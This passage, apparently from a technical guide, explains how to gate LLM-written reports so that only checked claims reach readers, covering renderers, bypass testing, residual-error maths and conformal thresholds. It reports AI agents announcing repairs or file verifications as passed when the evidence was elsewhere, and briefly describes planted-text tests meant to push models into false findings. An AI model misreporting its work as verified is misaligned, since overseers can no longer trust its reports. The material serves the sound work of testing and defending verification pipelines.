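One likely reason is that the prompt shows the type of each evidence item but not the type each claim needs. The models learn the rule only from the error messages in the repair pass, and even then they often fail to apply it. Sonnet's type errors fell only from 985 to 841. Listing the rules in the first prompt might prevent many of these errors, and Gupta suggests going further by restricting what the model can output.

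This is also why the rejection rates are not hallucination rates. A sentence can give the correct fee for a real card and still fail because it cites the category winner. A different set of rules would reject a different share of the same sentences.

### What the raters found

Gupta had three people with a computer science background rate 25 claims without seeing the gate's decisions. The gate had accepted 10 of the claims and rejected 15 because of their evidence identifiers, names or numbers. The raters judged whether each claim mentioned only names and numbers from the evidence shown. On average, two raters gave the same answer 74% of the time.

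A majority of the three raters agreed with the gate on only half of the claims. Part of the disagreement comes from four claims that all three raters accepted but the gate rejected, mainly over trailing zeros. One of these claims correctly gave a card's share of online spending as $6,000.00, but its claim record listed the number as 6000.0 instead of 6000.00. Code that compared the numeric values would have accepted it.

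In one case, the gate accepted a claim that all three raters rejected because it mentioned "general purchases", which was not in the evidence. The model had left the relevant fields of the claim record empty, so the gate did not check the phrase. A renderer that builds its sentences only from the fields of the record would not have printed the phrase.

The sample contained mostly rejected claims, so the disagreement does not give an error rate for the whole system. It does show that the gate's check differed slightly from the raters', because the gate checked the strings in the claim record while the raters read the sentence.

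In a separate study of 25 claims that had failed on evidence type, a majority of the three raters agreed with the gate on 22. One rater agreed only 71% of the time because they accepted a table of final totals as evidence for a comparison. That is a reasonable view, and a less strict rule would allow it. Every claim in the sample had failed, so the study can't show how often the gate accepts the wrong evidence.

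The results come from one subject, credit cards, and from artificial profiles. Gupta worked alone, so the same person designed the gates, wrote the prompts and ran the tests. He also didn't compare the system with a fixed template. Since the evidence is already structured, code could fill in sentences such as "This card earns $1,031.00 a year" without a model or any repair, and with almost no risk of a wrong number. So we can't tell from the study whether the model's explanations are worth the effort of checking them.

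### When a repair pass works better

A model is more likely to fix a failed claim when the error message leaves it little to work out. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a checker for numerical answers about company accounts. The checker looks up the figures in the machine-readable version of the accounts, finds the formula without relying on the model's answer, and does the calculation. For Apple's operating expenses in 2025, it adds research spending of $34,550 million to selling and administrative costs of $27,601 million and gets $62,151 million. If a model answers $34,550 million, the checker can report the figures, their sum, and that the answer is too low.

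The table gives the share of wrong answers that models corrected on one set of questions. The generic message only told the model to revise its calculation.

| Error message | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fin-o1-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, one attempt | 23.1% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Specific, one attempt | 40.5% | 57.0% | 46.3% |
| Specific, up to three attempts | 55.6% | 69.9% | 47.7% |

Hall and colleagues did not use the same set of wrong answers in each row, so some of the difference may come from the questions. On a second, smaller set, the generic message led to no corrections, while three attempts with specific messages corrected between 9.1% and 50.0%.

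If a claim fails because its number is wrong, and the checker has already calculated the right one, the pipeline may not need a repair pass. Code could print the right number directly. A repair pass makes more sense when the sentence around the number also needs to change.

Repair can also make a correct claim incorrect if the gate is wrong. Hall and colleagues' checker rejected a correct answer for 2025 because it compared the answer with data for 2026. An error message based on that comparison would push the model towards the 2026 figure, which the gate would then accept. Repeated rejection of the same claim is therefore a good reason to ask a person instead of trying again.

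### Referring claims to a person

A person can settle questions that the gate can't, but has to know what to answer. When Hall and colleagues' checker cannot find a figure or a formula, it returns a separate verdict, "abstain", and reports what is missing. An accountant can answer "Which definition of operating margin does this company use?" much faster than "Please check this claim."

The workload depends heavily on the material. With answers from GPT-5.5, the checker abstained on none of 600 questions that the researchers had built from calculations in the filings, but on 20 of the 67 questions from an existing benchmark, FinanceBench. At one minute per claim, reviewing the 3,014 failed claims in the study by Mulakkayala and colleagues would have taken about 50 hours. Most teams will have to refer only the claims that affect the report's conclusions.

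Looking for missing caveats is among the best uses of a reviewer's time. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors caught omissions in clinical notes about as often as other errors. To find a missing caveat, the reviewer needs to see the whole report and the evidence, not just a list of rejected claims. Checking whether a name is on a list is better left to code, which gives the same answer every time. Gupta's raters often disagreed on questions of roughly that kind.

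### Halting the report

Halting gives the strongest protection, but it quickly becomes impractical if any failed claim can trigger it. If a gate wrongly rejects a share $p$ of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it halts a sound report with $n$ claims is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a gate wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, and a single rejection stops the whole report, it would stop about 60% of reports with 30 supported claims ($1 - 0.97^{30} \approx 60\%$), assuming the errors are independent.

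It makes more sense to halt when a fault casts doubt on the gate's other decisions, for example when the evidence no longer matches its digest. Mulakkayala and colleagues stop the run if a model fails to load or a record has the wrong format. They note that a component that failed to load can leave the same trace as one that found nothing to do. If the pipeline carried on, a report could look clean only because the checker was broken.

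The pipeline should also stop a report if its main finding fails, if too few claims survive to answer the user's question, or if a required caveat is missing and the report would be pointless once the renderer removed the claim it qualifies. Stopping early, as MedSci Skills does between stages, wastes less work.

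## Keeping every claim on the checked path

A gate can make the right decision without affecting what people read. In Santos-Grueiro's test with real tool output, the gate that groups records by origin validated none of the 32 false claims with a shared origin. But each draft also had a free-text field for the model's answer, which the gate did not control. In all 32 cases that field repeated the false claim, so a reader would have seen it even though the gate's log would have shown a success.

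Santos-Grueiro found the problem while checking the implementation and added a renderer that builds the report only from records of claims the gate has decided, ignoring the free-text field. With the renderer, all 32 false claims appeared as "insufficient" and all 32 supported claims as "validated". The reports matched the gate's decisions in all 480 cases where the model had seen the output of all three tools together, and in all 384 where it had seen the output of one tool at a time.

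These figures show that the reports match the gate's decisions. The 480 reports came from only 160 drafts, each judged under three versions of the rules, and the renderer is fixed code. The perfect score is therefore more like a passed software test than a statistical result, which is why Santos-Grueiro reports it separately from the comparison of gates. The score also doesn't show that the decisions were right. If the gate wrongly validates a claim, as it did with 6 false claims about clean programs, the renderer prints it as a validated finding.

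### Listing everything a reader can see

A builder can look for bypasses like this one in five steps:

1. List every piece of text, number and image in the finished report, and in anything sent along with it.
2. Trace each item to a claim record and its gate decision.
3. Remove any item without a decision, replace it with fixed wording that makes no claim, or label it as unchecked.
4. Make every error and timeout withhold the affected text.
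5. Check again whenever the text, the evidence or the rules change.

The list should start from a finished report, because a list based on the claim records will omit anything the builder forgot to record. The table applies this to the invented report on school tutoring, in which tutored pupils gained 12 points and similar pupils without tutoring gained 11.

| What the reader sees | How an unchecked claim can get in | What to do |
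|---|---|---|
| Title | "Tutoring raises maths scores" asserts a cause | Use a neutral title, or build it from an accepted claim |
| Summary | It gives the 12 points without the comparison | Print the same claim records again, with their required companions |
| Section headings | "Good value for money" is a judgment | Choose from a fixed list, such as "Costs" |
| Charts and captions | The caption explains a rise that the chart only displays | Draw the chart from accepted values and print the caption from a record |
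| Table labels | "Points" becomes "per cent" | Take the unit from the claim record |
| References | A listed source seems to support the text | Print only sources that accepted claims cite |
| Covering email | The model summarises the report again | Send fixed text |
| Later edits | "At one school" becomes "at schools" | Change the claim record and run the gate again |

For the second step, the renderer needs to record the source of each piece of text it prints. Text that comes from neither an accepted claim nor wording that a person has approved is a bypass. A log that lists where each claim appears, as RARE-Guard's does, is not enough on its own, because text without a claim record has no entry in it.

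If the code finds a field with no decision, it should stop with an error. Otherwise, items can go missing unnoticed, as happened in *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026). The researchers tested a catalogue of 69 small tasks for AI agents, such as repairing a set of accounts or completing a contract. Each task has a gate that decides whether the agent's work is finished. Their measuring software could read only one type of gate, so tasks with other types disappeared from the results without warning. A safeguard against unjustified omissions missed them too. After the researchers fixed the software and made a missing verdict an error, the number of tasks covered rose from 34 to 57.

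Labelling text as unchecked is weaker than removing it, since readers may overlook the label. It suits background material better than findings.

### Errors and later changes

A pipeline that fails closed still needs a rule for what to do after it withholds the text. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that when the gate finds a malformed file, the right response depends on who was responsible for the file. If the model wrote it, the gate should reject it and explain the fault, because the model can try again. If the file belongs to the gate, such as its reference data, the run should stop, because a new draft won't help.

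The builder can settle this in advance by listing the files that the model may not change. Bhardwaj and colleagues had such a list but did not use it this way at first. As a result, when the agent's work was merely empty or malformed, 24 of their checkers reported that they could not run, and the run ended before the agent could correct its work.

A default value can also turn an error into an acceptance. In RARE-Guard, a record with no known origin makes the claim "insufficient". If the code assigned it a new origin instead, the record would count as additional, separate support. The publishing step needs the same caution. The log verifier by Bhardwaj and colleagues returns an error both when a log fails verification and when the result is inconclusive. A publishing script that treated an inconclusive result as a success would approve a report because evidence was missing.

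Complete mediation also covers text that has changed since its check, so the pipeline must detect changes. The renderer can compute a digest of the finished report, and the publishing step can reject any file whose digest differs. The reference digest must be stored where the editor and the model can't write to it. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain why using their log, in which each entry includes a digest of the previous one. Anyone who can rewrite the entire log can also recompute all the digests, so an edit is detectable only if someone has kept a copy of the last digest elsewhere.

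An editor who wants to improve a sentence should change the claim record, run the gate and render the report again. This is slower than editing the finished file, but a direct edit would bypass the gate. The gate must also recheck a claim whenever the evidence it cites changes, or the rules or model used to decide it change.

### Gates that run without having any effect

Even if every field leads to a gate, the gate may check the wrong thing. In an early study, Santos-Grueiro tested a set of protections that included stronger instructions, filtering of suspicious text and a validator that checked the model's output. The planted target, for example a false finding, appeared in 28 of 480 cases with these protections and in 38 of 480 without them. In all 28 cases, the target was in the draft before validation and remained there afterwards. The validator had checked a different object in 25 of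 them and had not checked the relevant field in the other 3.

When Santos-Grueiro ran the validator on drafts written without the protections, the number with the target fell from 38 to 25. The validator had no effect on the other set of drafts, which an average over both sets would have hidden. A builder can find this fault by logging the exact text the gate examined and comparing it with the text in the report.

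Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defects in their own gates, all of which had passed review. In 20 cases a gate accepted bad work, and in another 14 a gate still did so after a first repair. In 11 cases a gate reported that it could not check work it should have rejected, and in 2 a gate rejected good work.

Many of these gates passed because the thing they were meant to check was missing. One task asked an agent to repair a set of accounts. The gate verified that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. Both conditions hold if there are no transactions at all. In symbols, if $S$ is the set of transactions and $P(x)$ means that transaction $x$ has a category, the condition

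$$\forall x \in S: P(x)$$

is true whenever $S$ is empty. The instructions told the agent not to delete rows, but no code checked that it had obeyed. The repaired gate has a list of the original transaction identifiers and confirms that none has disappeared.

If a report gate accepts a draft whenever every extracted claim passes, it will also accept a draft when the extractor crashes and returns an empty list. The gate should therefore require the report's essential claims to be on the list, and treat an empty list as an error unless the draft itself is empty.

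A gate's own design can also leave it with nothing to check. One of the gates checked whether legal citations were real. It built its search pattern from a file of known law reports, then looked up each match in the same file. An invented case in a series that wasn't in the file never matched the pattern, so the gate found no citations to check and passed the document. The gate was weakest on the citations most likely to be invented. A safer design would first find anything shaped like a citation, then look it up. Any citation that couldn't be settled from the file would be undecided, and a gate that fails closed would withhold it.

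Requiring certain sections isn't enough if the gate only checks for their headings. One task was to complete a runbook, a set of instructions for operating a system. Its gate accepted a document with all seven required headings and nothing beneath them. Bhardwaj and colleagues corrected that gate but missed the same fault in three others, for a privacy policy, a confidentiality agreement and a data-processing agreement. Whoever repairs a gate should therefore check the other gates for the same fault. A research report could likewise have a "Limitations" heading with no limitations under it, so its gate should check for the caveats themselves, by their claim identifiers.

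### Trusting the producer's own "pass"

A gate can also fail because it takes its answer from the object it is judging. Bhardwaj and colleagues required every pass to come with a reason, but the code checked for an empty reason by calling a function that belonged to the submitted object. An object with its own version of that function could therefore pass without a reason. In another case, the log recorded which gate had made each decision, but took the name from the gate itself. Both fields were present and filled in, so a check for missing items would not have helped. The fix is to have the surrounding code compute these values itself.

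In a report pipeline, the model might write "verified" in a claim record. The gate should ignore that field, and preferably the record format shouldn't allow it.

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, examined how reliable such statements are on AITRAP, a platform where AI agents solve problems together. A coordinating agent announces repairs to the platform's software and marks them as passed. In 179 announcements, they found 10 claims of a specific change to a specific file. They searched each file for the change and did not find it in 4 of the 10. Eight of the announcements gave enough detail for someone else to check, and all 4 failures were among those 8.

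The details are less alarming than the totals, because the audit doesn't confirm that any of the four repairs was missing altogether. In two cases the change was in a different file. In the third it was in a file with the right name but in a directory outside the search, and in the fourth Lei and Lei could not reproduce their own negative verdict. They also run the agent they audited, and they read the code without testing it in operation. The 50% failure rate comes from only 8 checkable claims from one system (95% confidence interval 16% to 84%), so it is very weak evidence about other systems.

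Another of their tests required the file to have been last modified at or after the announcement, and 3 of the 10 claims failed. This result is hard to interpret because an agent that repaired a file and announced the repair a minute later would also fail.

Still, a wrong location is a fault in a report, because a reader who follows the reference will not find the evidence. The audit is a good reason to have code open the cited location and check for the evidence, even when the announcement sounds confident.

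Bhardwaj and colleagues ran into a similar case when they compared agents from several companies. One agent created its file outside the folder that the gate checked, then reported that it had created and verified the file. Because the folder was unchanged, the gate correctly rejected the work four times. The researchers nearly published this as a failure of the agent before they found that their own configuration was partly to blame. The gate was correct not to rely on the agent's report, but its verdict did not show why the file was missing from the folder.

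### Testing the path with planted claims

Inspection will not find all of these faults, so a builder should also plant false claims and see whether any reach the reader. In the tutoring report, a false claim could be that tutored pupils gained 47 points. The test puts the claim into one field of the draft at a time, including the title, the summary and every caption, and runs the rest of the pipeline each time. Code then searches the finished file for the claim and the log for a rejection with the right reason. If the claim is missing from the file but the log shows no rejection, something other than the gate may have removed it.

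Inserting the claim after the model has written its draft is better than hoping the model will produce it. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, planted text reached the model in all 32 sessions but never led to the unsafe action it was meant to provoke. The check on actions therefore had nothing to refuse, so the test gave no evidence about whether the check worked.

Each test also needs a true claim in the same field, because a pipeline that prints nothing would stop every false claim. Finally, the builder should switch off the gate and rerun the test. The false claim should now appear and the test should fail. If the test still passes, it isn't testing the gate.

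Bhardwaj and colleagues searched their own software's 2,811 test functions and found 14 that could pass without checking anything. Three of them were security tests on the tools available to an agent, and all three still passed after the researchers removed every tool.

Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend asking, for each rule in a pipeline, which test would fail if somebody deleted the code that enforces it. All 69 of their tasks declared a time limit, for example, but the code checked it only between attempts, so one task with a 120-second limit ran for over 300 seconds. The same question applies to the banned phrases in claim-locked reporting, which the model receives only as an instruction.

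An obvious falsehood such as the 47 points tests whether the path is complete. Testing whether the gate recognises subtler errors takes more varied claims, preferably written by people who have not seen its rules, because the gate's author will tend to plant the errors it was written to catch.

Bhardwaj and colleagues used two methods to avoid this. They planted some defects with simple code that damaged finished work and had no access to the gates. Other defects came from five AI agents that saw only the purpose of a task and an example of finished work. The agents wrote 38 defective versions, which exposed 16 faults in the gates. Four of these faults were in a task whose requirement linked two files. The simple code could not test that requirement because it changed only one file at a time.

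After repairs, the gates accepted none of the 209 defective items from the two methods. The researchers then left the gates unchanged and tried new kinds of damage.

| | Original defects, after repairs | New kinds of defect, before repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Defective items accepted | 0 of 209 | 14 of 60 (23.3%) |
| Sound items rejected | 0 of 62 | 0 of 35 |

The original code had emptied entire files or filled them with meaningless text. The new code kept the structure but removed the content, and so exposed the three gates that accepted headings with nothing beneath them. The zero in the first column showed mainly that the researchers had fixed all the faults their first set of defects could expose. Old tests are still worth keeping because they show whether a fix has stopped working, but a perfect score on them is weak evidence that the gates catch new kinds of error.

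Planted claims need correct labels too. At first, the gates seemed to have wrongly accepted 21 of the 67 new defects, but the researchers removed 7 cases after reviewing them by hand, leaving 14 of 60, or 23.3%. One task, for instance, prohibited fixed pauses in test code. Deleting the code also deleted the pauses, so the gate was right to accept the result. The same team wrote the gates, created the new defects and judged the disputed cases, so 23.3% is a rough figure for one set of gates, not an estimate for gates in general.

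### The model's connecting prose

The prose that joins one claim to the next is the hardest text to keep on the checked path. Suppose two claims about the tutoring programme have passed the gate, that pupils gained 12 points and that it cost $300 per pupil. The model connects them by writing, "Thanks to this modest investment, scores rose by 12 points." The number is right, but the model has added two unsupported claims, that the programme caused the rise and that $300 is modest.

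VERITYGATE let through a phrase that was missing from its claim record. In claim-locked reporting, code prints the claims but the model writes whole paragraphs around them, so those paragraphs are the most likely source of the unsupported content that reviewers found.

The safest choice is to remove this prose, as Santos-Grueiro's renderer does. The report then consists of claims, their statuses and fixed wording. Such a report works well for a security analyst who needs a list of findings, but less well for someone who needs to understand how they fit together.

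A second choice is to limit what the prose can express. Banning numerals, as SGDB does, prevents wrong figures but still allows unchecked claims such as "thanks to this modest investment". A stricter rule would let the model connect claims only with approved phrases, each with a condition that code can check. The renderer could allow "by contrast" only if two claims about the same measure have opposite directions, and "because" only if the gate has accepted a causal claim that links the two. Each type of report would need its own conditions, written by hand, and the prose would be somewhat repetitive.

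The third choice is to let the model write freely and send each connecting sentence through the gate as a new claim, with the claims it joins as its evidence. Code can look for new names and numbers, and a model can judge whether the sentence adds a cause, a comparison or an opinion. The sentence should have to pass both checks. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a simple result about this arrangement. If $A$ is the set of false sentences that the code accepts and $B$ the set that the model accepts, then the sentences that pass both checks number

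$$|A \cap B| \leq |A|.$$

Adding the model can therefore make the gate reject more good sentences, but it can't let more false ones through, however bad the model's judgment is. If passing either check were enough, adding the model could let more false sentences through but couldn't cause more good ones to be rejected.

The guarantee is weaker for connecting prose, because code will accept nearly any sentence without names or numbers. That leaves most of the checking to the model, which will miss some unsupported sentences.

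Rejecting a connecting sentence by mistake does little harm. The claims on either side have their own records and stay in the report, so the report reads less smoothly but loses no findings. The gate can therefore be much stricter with connecting sentences than with claims, and the pipeline can drop any that fail without trying to repair them. This works only if every important caveat has its own claim record, since a caveat stated only in a connecting sentence would be lost if that sentence were dropped.

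## Measuring the errors that remain

Even if the gate checks every claim, it will sometimes make the wrong decision and release an unsupported one. The team that runs the pipeline needs to know how many unsupported claims get through and how many good claims the gate rejects. It needs both numbers because a gate can have a low residual error by rejecting nearly everything, or no false rejections by accepting everything. Gupta found with repair passes that the share of claims that survive can rise while readers get fewer verified claims. The team should therefore report four quantities together.

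| Quantity | What to count | How it can look good by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Residual error | Unsupported claims, as a share of all released claims | The gate drops almost everything |
| False rejection rate | Supported claims that the gate refuses, as a share of the supported claims it examines | The gate accepts everything |
| Supported claims delivered | The number in each released report | The report is long and also has many errors |
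| Bypass share | Claims that reach the reader without a gate decision, as a share of the draft | Every claim goes through a gate that catches nothing |

### A formula for residual error

Let $p$ be the unsupported share of the draft, $r$ the share of those claims that the gate catches, $f$ the false rejection rate and $b$ the bypass share. The gate sees only a share $1-b$ of the claims. It therefore removes a share $(1-b)r$ of the unsupported claims and $(1-b)f$ of the supported ones. If the claims that bypass the gate are unsupported as often as the others, the residual error is

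$$E = \frac{p\,[1-(1-b)r]}{p\,[1-(1-b)r] + (1-p)\,[1-(1-b)f]}.$$

The table applies this to an invented draft of 100 claims, of which 20 are unsupported.

| Case | Unsupported claims released | Supported claims released | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 20 | 80 | 20.0% |
| $r = 0.9$, $f = 0.1$, no bypass | 2 | 72 | 2.7% |
| Same gate, 10% of claims bypass it | 3.8 | 72.8 | 5.0% |
| Gate catches every unsupported claim, 10% bypass it | 2 | 72.8 | 2.7% |
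| Gate makes no mistakes at all, 10% bypass it | 2 | 80 | 2.4% |

If a tenth of the claims bypass the gate, improving the gate until it catches every unsupported claim reduces errors no more than closing the bypass and leaving the gate as it is, and closing the bypass will often be easier.

The formula may also underestimate the errors that bypasses let through, since text that escapes the gate can contain more errors than the rest. Santos-Grueiro, for example, found that every false claim the gate had stopped appeared in a free-text field that bypassed it. The count therefore has to start from the finished report, not from the gate's log.

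A false rejection rate needs a clear denominator, because the same errors can give different percentages. In the second row, the gate rejects 8 of the 80 supported claims, or 10%. Those 8 claims are 31% of the 26 claims it rejects.

### What real checkers would leave behind

Do Rosario and Atef measured $r$ and $f$ for GPT-6 Astra and Jev. Astra caught 85.9% of the unsupported claims and refused about 27% of the supported ones. Jev caught 76.8% and refused about 18%. The first row of the next table is calculated from their sample, in which 40% of the claims were unsupported. The other rows are calculated from the formula with the same rates and no bypass.

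| Unsupported share of the draft | Residual error with Jev | Residual error with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

A better draft reduces the residual error much more than a switch from Jev to Astra does. The switch also loses more supported claims. From a draft with 80 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones, Jev would deliver about 65 supported claims and Astra about 59. Plain accuracy does not show this tradeoff. It is slightly higher for Jev (79.8%) than for Astra (78.4%) because most claims in the sample are supported and Jev accepts more claims.

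Rajput and colleagues found that better writers make subtler mistakes on maths problems. If the same is true of reports, $r$ may fall as $p$ falls, which would make the lower rows too optimistic. A team should therefore measure $r$ on real drafts from its own writing model rather than on planted defects.

The most direct way to measure these errors is to have people check a random sample of released claims for mistakes and a sample of rejected claims for correct ones that were wrongly rejected. The samples need to be fairly large. If reviewers find no errors in 100 released claims, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$).

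The gate's own model is a poor substitute for these reviewers. Every released claim has already passed that model's check, so repeating the check would give an estimate of residual error close to zero, however many errors the model had missed.

### From single claims to whole reports

Most readers care whether the report in front of them contains an error, and a low rate per claim can still leave errors in most reports. If errors are independent, the chance that a report with $n$ claims contains at least one is

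$$1-(1-E)^n.$$

At a residual error of 2.7% per claim, the chance that a report contains at least one error is 24% with 10 claims, 51% with 26 and 87% with 74. For 95% of 74-claim reports to be free of errors, the residual error must fall to about 0.07%, or one claim in 1,400.

Errors often cluster, for example when the model misreads one source and draws several claims from it. The same number of errors then affects fewer reports than if they were scattered. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* gives rates per claim and per answer for short answers to questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Before any filtering, 86.4% of the claims by Llama 3.1 8B were supported, but only 64.8% of its answers were free of unsupported claims. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 76.4% and 65.3%. The models' rates differ by ten points when measured by claim but are nearly equal when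 measured by answer, which is a good reason to publish both. The comparison is rough because each model graded its own answers.

### Setting a threshold from labelled examples

Many gates score each claim and accept those above a threshold. These scores are often not accurate probabilities, so a claim that scores 95% may not have a 95% chance of being supported. Among claims that Jev scored as about 5% likely to be supported, people had labelled 29% as supported.

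*Conformal factuality* sets the threshold from labelled examples instead. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced it in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. The method aims to limit the chance that a report contains any unsupported claim at all. It works like this:

1. Collect $n$ drafts of the kind the pipeline will write, split them into claims, and have people label each claim as supported or unsupported.
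2. Score every claim with the checker that the gate will use.
3. For each draft, write down the highest score of any unsupported claim. A threshold at that score would remove every unsupported claim from the draft.
4. Sort these $n$ scores from lowest to highest. If the acceptable chance of an error is $\alpha$, take the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
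5. In each new draft, keep only the claims that score above this value.

Suppose a team has nine labelled drafts and wants 80% of its reports to be free of unsupported claims. The highest score given to an unsupported claim in each draft, sorted from lowest to highest, is 0.31, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.60, 0.66, 0.71, 0.83 and 0.94. Then $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.83.

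A new draft also has a highest-scoring unsupported claim, though nobody knows which one it is. If the new draft comes from the same source as the others, that claim's score is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions in the sorted list. In eight of those positions the score is below 0.83, so the threshold removes every unsupported claim. This holds even if the checker is inaccurate, but a poor checker gives high scores to some unsupported claims, which raises the threshold and makes the gate discard more supported claims to reach the same target.

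The method needs more examples for a stricter target. With fewer than 19 labelled drafts, the position for a 95% target falls beyond the end of the list of scores, so the only safe threshold is one that removes everything. A 99% target needs at least 99 drafts. Even with 30 drafts, the threshold for 95% is the highest score on the list, so one unusual draft can determine it.

### What the guarantee assumes

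The main assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the labelled drafts and the new one could have come in any order without changing the statistics. Short drafts are therefore a bad basis for setting the threshold for long reports. A long report has more unsupported claims, so at least one is more likely to score above the threshold.

The labels also have to be right. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in crowd workers' earlier labels that they labelled the claims themselves, for 50 questions from each of three datasets. The step that joins the surviving claims into text must not add or remove any claims. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for this step, which in a gated pipeline would let unchecked text reach the reader. A renderer that prints the accepted claims meets this requirement much better.

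The guarantee also holds on average over many possible sets of labelled drafts, so a team that labels one set could be well above or below its target without knowing. In tests that used half of the 50 questions to set the threshold, the share of outputs without false claims had a standard deviation of about 9 points. The team needs a second labelled set to check, because results on the data used for tuning look too good. When Do Rosario and Atef chose their cascade's threshold on the same claims they scored, its balanced accuracy was 1.7 points higher than in a fair test.

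In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, filtering biographies written by GPT-4 raised the share with no false claims from about a quarter to about 80%, but removed around half of the claims. An improvement of about 15 points required removing a quarter of the claims on Natural Questions and a tenth on maths problems. One draft about "John Estes" listed four people with that name, and the filtered version mentioned only the blues guitarist, with the years of his birth and death.

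A looser guarantee that requires only a chosen share of the remaining claims to be right saved few additional claims from removal, though it might seem better suited to long reports.

### How well the guarantee holds up

Later tests met their targets mostly by removing a lot of material. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* tested GPT-6 Luna on 60 questions from Natural Questions, and the table shows what happened to its answers.

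| Target | Claims kept | Answers with any content left | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| 80% | 63.0% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| 90% | 36.0% | 51.4% | 84.5% |
| 95% | 10.7% | 17.2% | 89.1% |

The last column falls short of each target because empty answers count as successes toward the target. The results were better on trivia questions, where 43.2% of the claims remained at the 95% target and 95.6% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found a similar spread with other models. Its filter kept between 20% and 60% of the claims at a 90% target, and between 4% and 31% at 95%.

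Part of the loss probably comes from the scores. Both studies score a claim by its similarity to a retrieved passage, which is poor evidence of support. Mohri and Hashimoto got their best results by generating five more answers and counting how many contained the claim. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that small entailment classifiers scored claims at least as well as language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. At strict targets, though, every scoring method they tried kept few of the true claims.

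They also deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption by setting the threshold on text by GPT-4 and applying it to text by the small model Qwen3-4B. The share of outputs without false claims could then fall below the target, especially in maths. Some classifiers still met the target, but they discarded many more true claims and did not meet it with every writing model. A team that changes its writing model therefore has to label new drafts, even if the gate stays the same.

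In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10% to 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the success rate dropped far below the target. Adding the same share of false claims to the labelled examples restored the guarantee but left many more outputs empty. If the examples contained too few false claims, the rate stayed well below the target. This is a serious weakness for pipelines that read hostile sources, because the team doesn't know in advance how many false claims an attacker will plant.

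A threshold can also meet its target overall but miss it for one kind of report. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a single threshold met its target on average, but left too many errors in answers about clinical knowledge and removed more claims than necessary from answers about professional medicine. Adjusting the threshold to each question brought both categories closer to the target without removing more claims overall. Both versions still removed a large share of claims, including about 82% of the correct ones in one setting.

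Fixed confidence limits transfer even less well from one model to another. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that investigate cyberattacks, removed every claim with a stated confidence below 0.9. GPT-6 Astra's reports kept 99.3% of their citation coverage, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's kept 46.4%.

The choice of measure affects how large these losses appear. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) reports *retention*, the share of all claims that remain, alongside the share of outputs without false claims. Retention falls even if the filter removes only false claims. Chen and colleagues instead measure *power*, the share of true claims that remain, which is one minus the false rejection rate. They also check whether the remaining text contains enough to answer the question. This check may be the most useful measure for a report, since supported claims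 about the background don't make up for a missing main finding.

### When automatic scores disagree

Labelling claims by hand is slow, so researchers often use automatic scores. Fan and colleagues tried two on reports about 30 clinical trials. *FActScore* checks a text fact by fact, and *SelfCheckGPT* generates several versions of a text and measures how well they agree. The table compares both scores with the reversals that a blinded reviewer found in reports on the same trials.

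| Method | FActScore | SelfCheckGPT | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 0.835 | 0.831 | 12.0% |
| Accuracy instructions | 0.840 | 0.825 | 8.9% |
| Fixed structure | 0.855 | 0.846 | 11.2% |
| Labelled evidence | 0.855 | 0.796 | 5.6% |
| Revision by second call | 0.856 | 0.840 | 10.1% |
| Hybrid template | 0.770 | 0.812 | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked | 0.552 | 0.974 | 0.0% |

Claim-locked reporting ranked last on FActScore and first on SelfCheckGPT. Among the other methods, neither score tracked reversals well. Fixed structure and labelled evidence had the same FActScore, but fixed structure reversed the direction twice as often. Labelled evidence had the fewest reversals apart from claim-locking, but the lowest SelfCheckGPT score of all.

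Two reports show how FActScore can go wrong. In one trial, the treatment decreased the outcome, but a free-form report stated the opposite. The report used numbers from the evidence and scored 1.00, the highest possible score. In another trial, the outcome rose from 2.77 to 5.76. The claim-locked report gave this change correctly but scored 0.00. Fan and colleagues attribute the low score to the report expressing the increase through the two numbers instead of repeating the evidence's phrasing.

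They had an interest in discounting a score that ranked their own method last, but the blinded reviewer's verdicts support them. The errors in the two reports also go in both directions, so a team can't correct for them by requiring a higher score.

Before relying on an automatic score, a team can test it by taking correct claims from its own reports, reversing the direction of each, and checking whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the score can't detect reversed claims, which are among the most harmful errors a report can contain.

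### Stable reports can be wrong every time

Consistency between runs is easy to measure because it needs no labels, but content that stays the same across runs can still be wrong. Fan and colleagues compare only the numbers, so "scores rose by 12 points" and "scores fell by 12 points" would count as a perfect match.

Suppose somebody swaps two labels in the data file for the tutoring report, so that the record shows a gain of 12 points for pupils without tutoring and 11 for those with it. Every run will report that tutored pupils gained less, and SelfCheckGPT will find that the runs agree. The mistake won't count towards the residual error either, because the record supports the claim. Only a check of the data and the analysis can find it.

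Agreement between runs is informative when the runs could easily have differed. A model that invents a birthplace may invent a different one on the next run, which is probably why counting repeated claims worked for Mohri and Hashimoto. In a claim-locked report, code guarantees that the runs agree, so their agreement doesn't show whether the claim is correct.

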